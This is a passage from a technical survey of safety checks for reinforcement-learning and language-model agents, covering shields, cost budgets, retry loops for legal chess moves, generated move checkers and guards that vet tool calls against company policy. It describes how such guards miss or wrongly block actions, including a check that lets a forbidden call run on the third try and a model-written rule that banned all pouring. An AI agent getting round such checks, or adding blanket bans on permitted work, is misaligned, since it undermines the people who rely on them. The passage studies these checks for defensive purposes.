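Ascari and colleagues directly compared all of these methods except the known-model shield. Their agent chooses whole maneuvers, such as driving to the next intersection. The shield learns how likely each maneuver is to finish without a violation and makes the agent less likely to choose riskier ones. On the larger map, agents trained with penalties from 0.1 to 1.0 never reached the goal. The shielded agent reached it with 83% fewer violations than the Lagrangian agent. On the smaller map, where the car sometimes repeated its previous move by accident, all the methods learned the task. The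 shielded agent committed about 80% fewer violations than either the penalty or the Lagrangian agent, and 75% fewer than an agent whose shield looked only one step ahead.

When the shield learned its risk estimates before the agent started training, violations on the smaller map fell by 99%. That figure probably omits any violations during the earlier data collection. The shield also had more information, since it used a correct rule and error-free sensors, while the other agents had to learn from their violations.

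*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) tested a shield that relies on a learned estimate of future cost, without a rule or model. On six robot tasks, CPO and a Lagrangian method both exceeded the cost limit, while the shielded agent's average cost mostly stayed below it. On one navigation task, the shielded agent earned noticeably less reward than CPO. The shield's guarantee covers only the expected cost, and allows it to exceed the limit by about 2Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the largest error in the cost estimates and γ is the discount factor for costs. With Δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the excess could reach 20, twice the limit of 10 used in most of the tasks. The evidence that the shield keeps costs below the limit therefore comes more from the experiments than from the proof.

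They also give an example in which a traditional shield is too strict. With an average cost limit of 0.5, the best policy takes a costly action half the time. A traditional shield blocks that action altogether and loses the reward. That loss matters if the cost is fuel or money. If the cost is an injury, the stricter shield is the better choice, because few designers would want a policy that causes an injury in half of all episodes.

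### Budgets for language-model agents

In recent work on language-model agents, cost limits mostly apply to resource use. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) trains a small controller that decides how much computation a fixed language model may use at each stage of a task. A multiplier sets the penalty for computation, rising when a batch of tasks exceeds the limit and falling otherwise. *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (2026) combines limits on web requests with costs for delays and failures. It notes that most earlier methods handled a single cost in short tasks.

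*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) instead sets a hard budget for each task and a price for each tool call. If the harness has the prices in advance, it can enforce the budget exactly by refusing any call that would exceed it. An average limit would let some tasks overspend as long as others spent less.

Authorization is harder to express as a cost. Deleting the wrong branches, for example, has a recorded cost of zero unless someone labels it as a violation. A shield needs a rule that a program can evaluate, such as "never write outside the project folder", and a request to clean up "old branches" doesn't contain one.

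## Proposing a move, checking it and trying again in games

Board games have complete rules that a program can evaluate, so a harness can check whether each move a language model proposes is legal.

1. The harness gives the model the current position and asks for a move.
2. The model writes a move, often after some reasoning.
3. A verifier tests whether the move is legal.
4. If the move is legal, the harness commits it. If not, the harness asks again, usually with a warning, until the model gives a legal move or runs out of attempts.

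The harness needs only the model's written answer, not its logits, so the loop works with models available only as an online service and with models that reason at length before answering.

### Why retrying can replace a mask

Suppose the harness repeats exactly the same prompt, so that each attempt is an independent draw from π(a | s), the probability that the model writes move a in position s. Let Z be the probability that a single attempt is legal:

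Z = Σ_b ν(s, b) π(b | s).

The harness commits a legal move a on attempt k if the first k − 1 attempts were illegal and the next one is a. This has probability (1 − Z)^(k−1) π(a | s). Adding up all the possible values of k gives

π(a | s) × [1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …] = π(a | s) / Z.

Sampling moves from a fixed policy until one is legal is the rejection sampling mentioned in the section on masking. A mask produces the same distribution, because it removes the illegal moves and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, Z.

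For example, a model might give 50% to an illegal bishop move, 30% to a knight move and 20% to a pawn move. Masking the bishop move raises the other two to 60% and 40%. With retries, the harness commits the knight move on the first attempt 30% of the time, on the second 15%, on the third 7.5%, and so on, for a total of 60%. The average number of attempts is 1/Z, where Z is the total probability of the legal moves, so here it is two. If the harness stops after four attempts, the knight move is still 1.5 times as likely as the pawn move, but 6.25% of the time the model has produced no legal move.

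The result holds only if the attempts are independent. Some models run at a temperature of zero, which removes randomness, so the same prompt tends to produce the same illegal move every time. Adding a warning also breaks the equivalence, because it changes the prompt. The warning can help if the model stops proposing the illegal move, but the harness is no longer sampling from the masked distribution.

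### Four attempts before a forfeit

Under Kaggle's chess rules, as Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe them, a model forfeits the game if it fails four times on the same move. If each attempt is illegal with probability q, independently of the others, the model fails all four with probability q⁴. Its chance of forfeiting a game in which it makes 40 moves is

1 − (1 − q⁴)^40.

| Illegal rate per attempt | Games forfeited with one attempt per move | Games forfeited with four attempts |
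|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 99% | 0.4% |
| 20% | over 99.9% | 6% |
| 30% | over 99.9% | 28% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 92% |

If a model gets four independent attempts at each move, doubling its rate of illegal proposals makes a forfeit on a given move 16 times as likely. The retries also help a weak model a great deal. In the matches that Frisoni and colleagues ran, a single illegal move lost the game, so about 99.5% of a model's moves had to be legal for it to complete 82% of its 40-move games. With four attempts per move, it would need only 73% of its proposals to be legal.

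By this arithmetic, a model would forfeit half of its games only if 36% of its attempted moves were illegal. Yet illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in the Game Arena competition that Lou and colleagues cite. Flash may have had a very high rate of illegal moves in chess, but another likely reason is that its mistakes were not independent.

### Why one model's mistakes come together

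A model that fails to account for a pinned piece on its first attempt can make the same mistake on its second, because the position has not changed. Its rate of illegal moves therefore varies by position, and the hard positions cause most of the forfeits.

Suppose a model's illegal rate is 80% in one position out of 20 and about 6% in the rest. The average is 10%, for which the table gives a forfeit rate of 0.4%. But the model fails all four attempts 41% of the time in each hard position, and a 40-move game has two such positions on average, so the model would forfeit about 56% of its games. In general, the average of q⁴ over positions is at least the fourth power of the average q, so the table gives the lowest forfeit rate consistent with a given average.

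Real models show this unevenness. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) tests models on the board game Ludo, where Alibaba's Qwen-Plus chose an illegal move in 4% of situations overall, but in 43% of those where the dice roll would have taken a piece past the finish square. If attempts were independent, four in a row would fail about three times in a million at the 4% rate and about three times in a hundred at the 43% rate. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) finds that illegal moves become more common as chess positions become less familiar. In the least familiar positions, every GPT model it tested chose illegal moves at least 70% of the time.

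*Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) tests retries more directly. Tang gave small language models 300 checkmate puzzles, containing 600 positions, and compared how often they found a legal move in one try and within ten. The last column shows how often ten independent tries would find a legal move if each succeeded at the single-try rate.

| Model | Legal in one try | Legal within ten tries | Expected if independent |
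|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMa 3B | 5.5% | 51.5% | 43% |
| RedPajama 3B | 19.3% | 50.8% | 88% |
| ChessGPT-Chat | 76.3% | 94.8% | over 99.9% |
| ChessGPT-Base | 83.7% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

Three of the four models did worse than they would have if their tries were independent. ChessGPT-Chat, which had been trained on chess, failed ten times in a row in about 30 positions, which would almost never happen with independent tries. OpenLLaMa did better than it would have with independent tries, and uneven difficulty can't explain that. Tang gives a temperature only for the ten-try runs, so the two columns may reflect different settings.

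Tang also ran a loop that gave feedback after each rejected move. The share of positions with a legal move within ten tries rose to 95.3% for RedPajama and 81.3% for OpenLLaMa. It changed little for the ChessGPT models, rising to 97.3% for Chat and falling to 98.3% for Base. The feedback listed every legal move, so a model only had to copy one, which makes these results weak evidence about the effect of a bare warning like Kaggle's. Some models kept repeating illegal moves despite the feedback, so Tang's harness erased the conversation after three failures in a row and started again from the original prompt.

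### How AutoHarness writes the checker

Under Kaggle's rules, each illegal move that reaches the game uses up an attempt. A checker inside the agent's own harness avoids this by letting the model retry before it submits a move. Standard software can check chess moves, but less common games need a checker written for them. Lou and colleagues at Google DeepMind had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the checker.

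Flash writes two Python functions that read the game's text display. `propose_action()` returns a random move that should be legal, and `is_legal_action()` returns true or false for a given move.

1. *Play.* The code plays ten copies of the game, for up to 1,000 steps. A run stops when the code makes an illegal move or crashes.
2. *Collect errors.* The system samples up to five failed steps, and a component called the critic combines their error messages.
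3. *Rewrite.* Flash receives the old code, the failed positions and the errors, and writes a new version.
4. *Choose what to improve next.* The system keeps all versions in a tree, where each version branches off the one it revised. It picks the next version to rewrite by Thompson sampling, a method that draws a random score for each option from a distribution reflecting how promising it looks, then takes the highest. The distribution depends on the share of legal moves the version made. The best versions are usually chosen, but a less successful one sometimes gets a turn, in case its approach turns out better.

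If `is_legal_action()` accepts a move that the game then rejects, both it and `propose_action()` are wrong, so Flash rewrites both. If `is_legal_action()` correctly identifies the move as illegal, Flash rewrites only `propose_action()`. The search ends when every move is legal or time runs out.

These two rules do not cover a checker that rejects a legal move. If `is_legal_action()` wrongly forbade castling, for example, and `propose_action()` never tried to castle, the code could still reach a perfect score. The model would be unable to castle during play, and no one would notice, as with a faulty handwritten mask.

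The finished code can serve as a *filter*, which lists legal moves for the language model to rank, a *verifier*, which checks the moves the model proposes, or a *policy*, which chooses moves without a language model.

### What the generated code achieved

Lou and colleagues tested the method on 145 games for one or two players from TextArena, a collection of text-based games. They left out nine games played in free-form conversation and removed any lists of available moves from the displays. Many of the 145 games are variants of one another, including 13 versions of the dice game Pig.

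For the 32 games used in later matches, the search took an average of 14.5 rounds. Chess took 64, the most of the 32, but a longer version of chess took only 16. The game Breakthrough took 2 rounds on its standard board and 136 on a small one. Much of the variation therefore seems to come from luck rather than the difficulty of the rules.

In new test runs, the code proposed its own moves and made only legal ones in all 145 games, although even 10,000 legal moves in a row can't rule out a rare error. When Flash proposed the moves and the code checked them, some illegal moves still got through in 7 of the 16 one-player games.

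| Game | Legal moves, Flash alone | Legal moves, Flash with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Peg Jump | 68.0% | 98.3% |
| Rush Hour | 82.2% | 97.2% |
| Fifteen Puzzle | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Minesweeper | 88.7% | 100% |

One plausible explanation is that a language model makes different mistakes from the code that tested the checker during the search. The checker is clearly useful, but contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract, it does not prevent every illegal move.

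Making fewer illegal moves was enough to put Flash ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that played without a checker. In two-player games, Flash with the checker won 56.3% of matches against Pro and lost 38.2%, and it did better than Pro in 9 of 16 games. It won 64.8% of matches against Flash without a checker. In one-player games, its average reward was 0.745, compared with 0.707 for Pro and 0.673 for Flash alone. Peg Jump and Rush Hour, where Flash had broken the rules most often, account for about two-thirds of its gain. Pro also made illegal moves in many games, so it would probably have benefited from a checker too. The comparison shows that a checker can make up for a smaller model, but Pro might still have an advantage if both models had one.

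The policy version did even better in the one-player games. For this version, the search scored code as

H = 0 if it made an illegal move, and 0.5 + 0.5r otherwise,

where r is the game's reward, from 0 to 1. Legal play therefore earned at least half the maximum score, and better play earned the rest. After an average of 89.4 rounds, the code reached an average reward of 0.870 in test games, slightly above the 0.844 of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort. It made no illegal moves and cost almost nothing to run, whereas the tests of GPT-5.2 at two effort levels cost about $640. GPT-5.2 with high effort was still better in five games, while the code was better in three. Lou and colleagues did not try this version on two-player games, where good play often requires searching through an opponent's possible replies.

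### What the method needs from its environment

The search needs an environment that reports illegal moves and can restart after each one. A text game does both easily. A company can rarely let an agent make repeated mistakes on its live customer database, though a realistic copy might work. The search must also be run separately for each game, and again if a game's rules change.

The method also can't produce a checker for authorization from an environment that reports only validity. In the branch example, the server accepted the deletion and reported success, so a search using that signal would produce a checker that approves the deletion.

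### Letting the model ask for the legal moves

A harness can let the model look up the legal moves instead of making it guess again. In *LLM CHESS*, a model can request the board, request the legal moves or make a move. It loses the game if it fails three times to give a valid reply, or if it uses ten exchanges without completing a move.

The main results cover 44 models that each played 30 games against an opponent that moved at random. Breaking these rules ended an average of 71.9% of games for models without special training for reasoning and 24.4% for reasoning models. Another 35 models lost every game this way.

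Some of these failures were replies without a usable action, not illegal moves. A larger set of models produced about 123 such replies and 75 illegal moves per 1,000 moves. Some models asked for the list of legal moves and then chose a move that wasn't on it. Unlike a mask, a list in the prompt doesn't stop a model from choosing other moves, so the harness still has to check the answer.

*LLM CHESS* also tested two reasoning models with different information. The scores below count a win as 100 and a draw as 50. FEN is a compact text notation for a chess position, including castling rights.

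| Legal moves | Board format | Grok 3 Mini (low effort) | o4-mini (low effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On request | Diagram | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| In every prompt | Diagram | 68.3 | 93.3 |
| On request | FEN | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| Not available | FEN | 36.7 | 86.7 |

o4-mini did better without the list when the first and last rows are compared, but the board format also changed. With FEN in both cases, removing the list lowered Grok's score by 27 points and o4-mini's by 8. The drop for o4-mini is only two or three games out of 30, so it could be chance. Putting the list in every prompt raised both scores, which suggests that having to ask for information caused some of the errors.

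A second model can also correct badly formed replies. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 32.3 on its own, and 62.4% of its games ended normally. When GPT-4.1 wrote the final reply after reading suggestions from R1 and two copies of a smaller model, every game ended normally and the score rose to 62.9.

*ChessArena* (2025) shows how much a list of legal moves can matter to a small model. A chess-trained version of Qwen3-8B lost no games with the list but nine without it, all by forfeit and after an average of six moves. OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model, lost 13 games without the list, 6 of them by forfeit. In *LLM CHESS*, where o3 could ask for the list, it forfeited none of its 89 games against an opponent that played random moves.

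### Newer models on Game Arena

Game Arena opened in August 2025 with an exhibition that o3 won. *The Spectator* called the quality of play "woeful" but reported that most of the games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* gives the first full ratings, with o3 at an estimated human rating of 1686 and xAI's Grok at 1395, roughly the level of club players. These ratings are more reliable than the exhibition result because they come from many games between every pair of models, as Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains.

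Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess ratings by February 2026, well ahead of the Gemini 2.5 models. Kelly does not say how much of the gain came from fewer illegal moves, but it could be a large part, at least for Flash, since illegal moves had caused most of the older version's losses. The *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, which accompanies *LLM CHESS*, states that the more capable reasoning models of 2025 had largely mastered following the game's instructions.

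The newest models still make illegal moves in chess, but now mainly when they have to track a changing board. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) examined written commentary on chess positions and found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely misread the current position but described continuations that became inconsistent after several moves. During a game, the harness can keep such errors from building up by supplying the actual position before each move. When models could look up the board and check moves for legality, most of the basic errors disappeared. The remaining errors were mostly tactical, such as overlooking an opponent's defense, which a legality check can't detect.

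## Checking tool calls before they run

A tool call has to pass several kinds of test, whereas one program can decide whether a chess move is legal. If an airline's agent proposes to cancel a reservation, for example, the call must have the right format, the reservation must exist, its flights must not have departed, and the airline's policy must allow the cancellation. Each test needs more information than the one before, and the later ones are harder to automate reliably.

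### Form

Each tool has a schema, which lists the arguments the tool takes and the values each can have. A booking tool's schema might require a user ID and a cabin that is "basic economy", "economy" or "business". Constrained decoding forces a language model's output to fit the schema. Before the model writes each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a well-formed call and gives all others zero probability. For example, after writing `"cabin": "`, the model can only continue with the start of one of the three cabin names. This is an action mask for tokens, and it works because a schema is simple enough for a program to compute the allowed next tokens from it.

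Masking invalid tokens can produce different calls from retrying until a whole call is well formed. Suppose a model begins a call in style A 90% of the time and in style B 10% of the time, but completes A correctly only 10% of the time and B every time. With retrying, 0.09/(0.09 + 0.10), or 47%, of the finished calls would be in style A. With masking, 90% would still be in style A, because its first token can lead to a valid call. Masking then forces an ending that the model would rarely have written, so the call fits the schema but its contents may be worse.

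A range check is another test of form. *PowerLens* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that saves battery power by adjusting 18 phone settings, such as a screen brightness between 0 and 4,096. Without checks, more than 20% of the actions that language models proposed were problematic. Checking each action against the phone's valid ranges and a set of rules for each type of app removed 96.5% of the violations. The system uses a language model for this check, although ordinary code could test the ranges exactly. The app rules go beyond form, because a well-formed command such as turning off GPS can still break a navigation app that is guiding someone.

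A tool may also accept a well-formed call that the rules forbid. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents that talk to simulated customers, use tools to read and change a database, and must follow a written policy. The tools enforce part of the policy. For example, they return an error if a payment method is not in the customer's profile. But the agent enters the number of bags the customer must pay for, and the tools don't check that number against the baggage allowance, which depends on the customer's membership and cabin. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) notes that the airline policy in a later version of τ-bench warns twice that the booking system does not check the cancellation rules. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tests guards only on violations that use a permitted tool, such as a transfer above the allowed amount, so a guard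 can't succeed by checking only the tool's name.

### Existence

Althoubi's checker for shell commands tests whether the programs and flags in a command exist. He sorts the results of an action into three classes. In a success, the action has its intended effect. In a clean failure, the action does not take effect and the agent finds out, so it can try again. In a silent failure, the action has the wrong effect and produces no error. He specifies the correct result of each test case before running anything, so he can count silent failures.

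The benchmark has 9,930 commands for 482 installed programs. Of these, 1,986 are valid commands from a collection of human-written examples. The others each contain one of four errors, with 1,986 commands per error: a nonexistent program, broken syntax, an invalid long flag such as `--fuzzy`, or an invalid short flag (a single dash and letter).

The checker uses `bash -n` to parse the command without running it and `which` to look for the program. It then compares the command's flags with those in the program's help text and manual.

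| Checks used | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and program | 50.0% | 0% |
| Syntax, program and long flags | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| Syntax, program and all flags | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| The same, but abstaining on ambiguous flags | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The first row is 50% because these two checks catch every error of two types and none of the other two, and the benchmark contains equal numbers of all four. Real agents may make the four types of error in very different proportions.

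The tests that confirmed the errors were largely the same ones the checker uses, although Althoubi describes them as independent. He used `which` and `bash -n` to confirm that a program was missing or the syntax was broken, so the checker was bound to catch all of those errors. He confirmed that a flag was invalid by checking that it didn't appear in the help text or manual, where the checker also looks. The checker had a list of flags for 91.1% of the programs and caught 91.6% of the invalid flags, so the catch rate mostly reflects how often it had a list. The 10.0% false-positive rate is better evidence because people had written the valid commands. All 198 false positives were real flags that the checker had failed to extract.

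A small test used 42 real commands from a Claude model. All were valid, so the test does not show how many real mistakes the checker would catch.

A checker can abstain when it can't tell whether an action is valid. For example, the letters after the dash form one flag in `find -name` but two flags in `ls -la`. When the checker let these ambiguous flags through, false positives fell from 10.0% to 7.0% and it caught just as many errors. However, the benchmark had no invalid flags of this kind, so the checker could not have missed any by abstaining.

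Althoubi suggests blocking a command only for broken syntax or a missing program, and warning the agent about a suspicious flag. This nearly eliminates wrong blocks, though `bash -n` rejects unfinished fragments and `which` misses shortcuts a user has defined in the shell. But a command with an invalid flag still runs if the agent ignores the warning.

### State

A well-formed edit can still go to the wrong place if the file has changed since the agent read it. If someone adds a line near the top before the agent replaces lines 40 to 52, the edit overwrites the wrong lines, and the editing tool still reports success.

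Althoubi measured how often this happens with 640 edits to 224 Python files. He changed the indentation or added and removed lines above the target, then applied each edit in several formats. Search-and-replace formats quote the code to change. A unified diff quotes the lines around it, and a line range gives only line numbers.

| Format | Correct after the file changed | Silently wrong |
|---|---|---|
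| Search and replace, exact match | 17.6% | 0% |
| Search and replace, ignoring whitespace | 57.1% | 0% |
| Search and replace, approximate match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line range | 0% | 99.1% |

Edits that used line numbers and edits that quoted the exact code to replace worked every time when the file had not changed. After a one-line shift, line-number edits corrupted 99.1% of the files. Edits that quoted code often failed in changed files, but they left the files intact because the quoted code no longer matched. Edits that named a function went to the wrong place 12.7% of the time even in unchanged files, because some files had two functions with the same name.

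The format alone does not prevent silent failures. When Althoubi had the tool accept the first of several exact matches instead of refusing, the silent error rate rose from 0% to 2.0%. Approximate matching also failed silently much more often on edits with several parts, in 39.3% of trials.

His own tool looks for a single exact match for the quoted code, then for a single match ignoring whitespace. If neither search finds one, it accepts an approximate match only if the similarity is at least 0.90 and exceeds that of the next-best match by at least 0.20. Otherwise it refuses. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials.

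When this tool abstains, it refuses the edit, whereas the command checker lets the command run. The tool applied only 51% of the single-part edits to changed files, compared with 98% for ordinary approximate matching, so it refuses about 47 more per 100 such edits to prevent about two silent errors. The stricter tool is worth using if an unnoticed error is worse than about 20 retries, which is likely when nothing else, such as a good set of tests, would catch the error.

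### Rules with a trigger, a check and a response

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing rules that check whether a call follows a written policy. Each rule names an event that triggers it, conditions to check, and what to do if they all hold. One rule is triggered by a bank transfer, checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and if so asks the user to confirm. Other rules can stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have the language model reconsider. The checks typically take less than 3 milliseconds.

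Wang and colleagues tested the language in three settings.

- *Code.* A coding agent received 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. Leaving out two categories in which its code did not contain the flaw in question, the rules flagged 333 of the 364 programs it tried to run, or 91%. On review, the researchers judged 58 of the 333 harmless.
- *Household robots.* The rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, such as pouring water on a laptop. Completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.
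- *Self-driving cars.* The rules prevented violations in all eight traffic scenarios.

The researchers wrote the coding rules to fit the benchmark's own risk categories, so the 91% does not show how well the rules would handle an unforeseen risk. They also had OpenAI's o1 write rules from a few examples. Its coding rules caught 87.3% of the risky cases it had not seen, but missed deletions of important system files that the examples did not mention. Its driving rules worked in five of the eight scenarios. One of its robot rules banned pouring altogether, which also stopped the robot from watering a plant.

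### Measuring success and reliability

Most tests of written policies use *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which extends τ-bench. Its Airline section has 50 tasks about booking, changing and canceling flights. In its 114 Telecom tasks, the simulated customer also has tools, and the agent may have to ask the customer to do things such as turn off airplane mode. A Telecom task counts as solved if the final state meets set conditions, such as a working connection.

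Scores from different papers may not be comparable because the benchmark changes over time. *MAD-OPD* (2026) uses a release with more than 75 corrections to the airline and retail tasks, and *SEATauBench* (2026) notes that τ³-bench adds banking and voice.

Researchers report two measures of success over repeated attempts. If an agent solves a task in c of n attempts, the estimates for k attempts are

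pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k),

averaged over all tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The first measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the chance that all of them do. If an agent solves a task in 7 of 10 attempts, pass@2 is 1 − 3/45, or 93%, and pass^2 is 21/45, or 47%.

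Pass@1 and pass^1 both equal the average success rate, which hides large differences in reliability. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@3 and a pass^3 of 50%. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task has the same average, but its pass@3 is 87.5% and its pass^3 is 12.5%. A company that serves each customer once cares more about pass^k, because a customer whose refund fails isn't helped by the fact that another attempt would have worked.

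Neither measure counts every policy violation. As Yao and colleagues point out, an agent that processes a return without asking the customer to confirm breaks the policy but can still leave the database in the correct state.

### Compiling a policy into guards

Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, had language models turn a company's policy document into code.

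1. *Match rules to tools.* A model finds the statements that apply to each tool and writes examples of calls that follow or break them. A person can correct the results.
2. *Write the guards.* A second step turns the examples into tests. A model then writes a guard function for each tool and revises it until the tests pass or it runs out of attempts.
3. *Check each call.* The guard runs just before its tool. If it finds a violation, it blocks the call and explains why, and the agent revises its plan.

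The best generated guards passed an average of 82% of a separate set of handwritten tests when people had matched the rules to the tools, and 75% when the matching was automatic.

Zwerdling and colleagues tested the automatic version on the 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The guards raised pass^1 from 45.0% to 68.5% and pass^10 from 22.7% to 50.0%. Reminding the agent of the policy before every action raised pass^10 only to 27.3%. But these tasks don't measure how often the guards block permitted calls, and a guard that blocked every change would probably have done well on them.

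*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tests guards of this kind on all 50 airline tasks with newer models. It also tests its own verifier, a language model that reads the policy and the conversation before each change to the database. If the verifier blocks a call, it tells the agent what is missing. The table shows pass^4.

| Agent | No guard | Compiled guards | Verifier that reads the conversation |
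|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The compiled guards made two of the three agents worse by blocking permitted changes. With Sonnet, they raised pass^4 from 96% to 100% on tasks that called for a refusal but lowered it from 50% to 19% on tasks that called for a change.

Kang and colleagues count 29 of the 43 requirements in the airline policy as dependent on the conversation or on earlier lookups. A guard that receives only the call can't check whether the customer agreed to it. When the researchers removed the conversation from the input to a version of their verifier, pass^1 on tasks that required a change fell from 26% to zero.

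Kang and colleagues attribute the compiled guards' poor results to this blindness, and state that the guards receive no chat history. But Zwerdling and colleagues list the chat history as one of a guard's three inputs, and *PolicyGuide* (2026) also describes the guards as able to use it. The poor results may therefore be due more to the particular guards tested than to a limit of compiled code. Still, code can't easily recognize all the ways a customer might agree to something.

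Code is better suited to checking facts in the records. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* describes 16 rules that a model compiled from the airline policy in one call. The rules gave the right answer in 32 of 33 handwritten tests. In one task, the correct solution was to upgrade a basic-economy ticket and then change its flights. The agent tried to change the flights first, and the gate correctly blocked the call because the change was not permitted until the upgrade had run.

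Developers can also check the compiled rules before using them. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles a policy into data instead of code, so a program can compare each rule with the tool schemas to confirm that the rule can work.

### How JevAct works

A guard on a tool runs only when the agent proposes a call, so it can't catch an agent that gives up without making a call it should have made. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, which checks both for proposed calls that shouldn't run and for needed calls that the agent never made. It combines compiled code with a small model that answers yes/no questions about the conversation.

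1. *Compile the policy.* Before any conversations take place, Claude Opus 4.6 writes three things for each tool that changes data. The first is a list of questions, such as whether the customer explicitly confirmed a cancellation. The second is a logical rule that combines the answers. The third is a Python function that calculates facts from the records, such as the hours since booking, and lists any violations they prove.
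2. *Wait for a trigger.* The agent works normally until it proposes a write call, which changes data or settings, or a hand-off, which passes the customer to a person or ends the attempt. Other actions run without a check.
3. *Check the call.* For a write call, the Python function looks for violations in the records, and the judge, a 27-billion-parameter model called Kev, gives a probability for each answer. If a requirement needs a "yes", JevAct counts the answer as "no" only when the probability of "yes" is 0.05 or less. It flags the call if the code finds a violation or the answers fail the rule.
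4. *Revise.* JevAct discards a flagged proposal and tells the agent what was wrong. The agent can correct the call, ask the customer for information or explain why it can't help. It gets two revisions for a write call and one for a hand-off.
5. *Commit.* A proposal that passes runs. Once the agent has used all its revisions, its next proposal runs without another check.

The compiler makes mistakes, so the developers added two corrections. First, they had the compiler review write calls that its code had flagged in earlier conversations and fix any false alarms. On separate airline tasks, this reduced false alarms from 11.3% to 1.4% of correct calls. Second, they dropped any question that signaled a violation in more than 10% of a tool's logged calls, because real violations are rare. This removed 17 of the 86 airline questions.

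The 0.05 threshold strongly favors letting calls through. If Kev gives a 10% probability that the customer confirmed a cancellation, the answer still counts as "yes". With accurate probabilities, this threshold would make sense only if blocking a correct call were 19 times as bad as allowing an incorrect one. In a replay of 260 airline calls, Kev's answers flagged 2 of the 159 correct calls and 32 of the 101 incorrect ones. Of the incorrect calls, 42 broke none of the conditions in the compiled questions, because the questions covered the policy but not everything the customer had asked for.

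Because of the last step, JevAct does not reliably prevent a forbidden action. If an agent proposes the same forbidden cancellation three times, JevAct flags the first two and runs the third. This keeps a faulty check from blocking a customer forever, which is reasonable for a system meant to complete more tasks. For an irreversible action, refusing or asking a person once the revisions run out would be safer.

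### What JevAct achieved

The table compares selected agents without and with JevAct, over three attempts per task.

| Tasks | Agent | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | GPT-4.1 | 45.6% → 83.3% | 11.4% → 17.5% |
| Telecom | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.8% → 100% | 39.5% → 80.7% |
| Telecom | Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.1% → 100% | 74.6% → 82.5% |
| Airline | GPT-4.1 | 66% → 82% | 36% → 46% |
| Airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% → 92% | 72% → 76% |
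| Airline | gpt-oss-20b | 66% → 70% | 48% → 44% |
| Airline | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% → 90% | 68% → 66% |

All eight agents improved on Telecom, by an average of 16.0 points in pass@3 and 16.9 in pass^3. GPT-4.1 became much more likely to solve a task at least once but only slightly more likely to solve it every time. On Airline, pass^3 rose for four of the six agents and fell for two. Each task is worth two points, so the small changes may be due to chance.

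The most common failure on Telecom is giving up too early, which the hand-off check targets directly, so the gains there probably don't come mainly from preventing forbidden actions. The check uses a list of troubleshooting steps compiled from the policy and sends the agent back if a necessary step seems to remain. The compiler had instructions not to treat a condition as ruled out if nobody had discussed it. For example, the agent can't skip the roaming settings just because the customer never mentioned traveling. JevAct does not use this check on Airline, where it would have flagged 26% of the hand-offs in conversations that ended correctly.

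The check often misidentified which steps remained. In a replay of 609 hand-offs, it named 319 of the 533 fixes the task still needed, but also 193 of the 245 it did not need. Some of the benefit may therefore come simply from telling the agent to keep trying. The gains also depended on the simulated customer. When gpt-oss-120b played the customer instead of GPT-4.1, pass^3 on Telecom changed by −1.8 points (95% confidence interval −7.9 to +4.4).

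In a single run on Airline, GPT-4.1 solved 50% of the tasks alone, 57% with only Kev's questions, 68% with only the compiled code, and 72% with both parts of the write check. The code accounted for most of the gain, and 68% and 72% differ by only two tasks. Flagging every write call once, whether or not it was correct, did not help GPT-4.1. In a test with three runs per task, it helped gpt-oss-120b as much as the full check did, raising pass^3 from 32% to 42%. That agent seems to have gained more from a second chance than from the judge's answers.

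### Looking before acting

An agent or its guard can often tell whether a call is permitted by first reading the relevant record. The retail rules in *LEANGUARD* (2026) require the agent to look up an order's status before changing it, because a customer can cancel only a pending order and return only a delivered one. In tasks that called for a change, Kang and colleagues found that unguarded agents skipped a required lookup before 15% to 34% of the changes they made, depending on the model. A change made without the lookup may still be correct, but only because the agent guessed right.

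The guard can also do the lookup itself. Zwerdling and colleagues built guards that can call read-only tools, for example to confirm that a flight has enough seats before the agent books it. Kang and colleagues counted 7 to 10 of these extra calls per task that required a change. JevAct's code instead uses only what the agent has already looked up and reports no violation if a record is missing. This avoids the extra calls, but if the agent skips a lookup, only Kev's questions can catch the omission.

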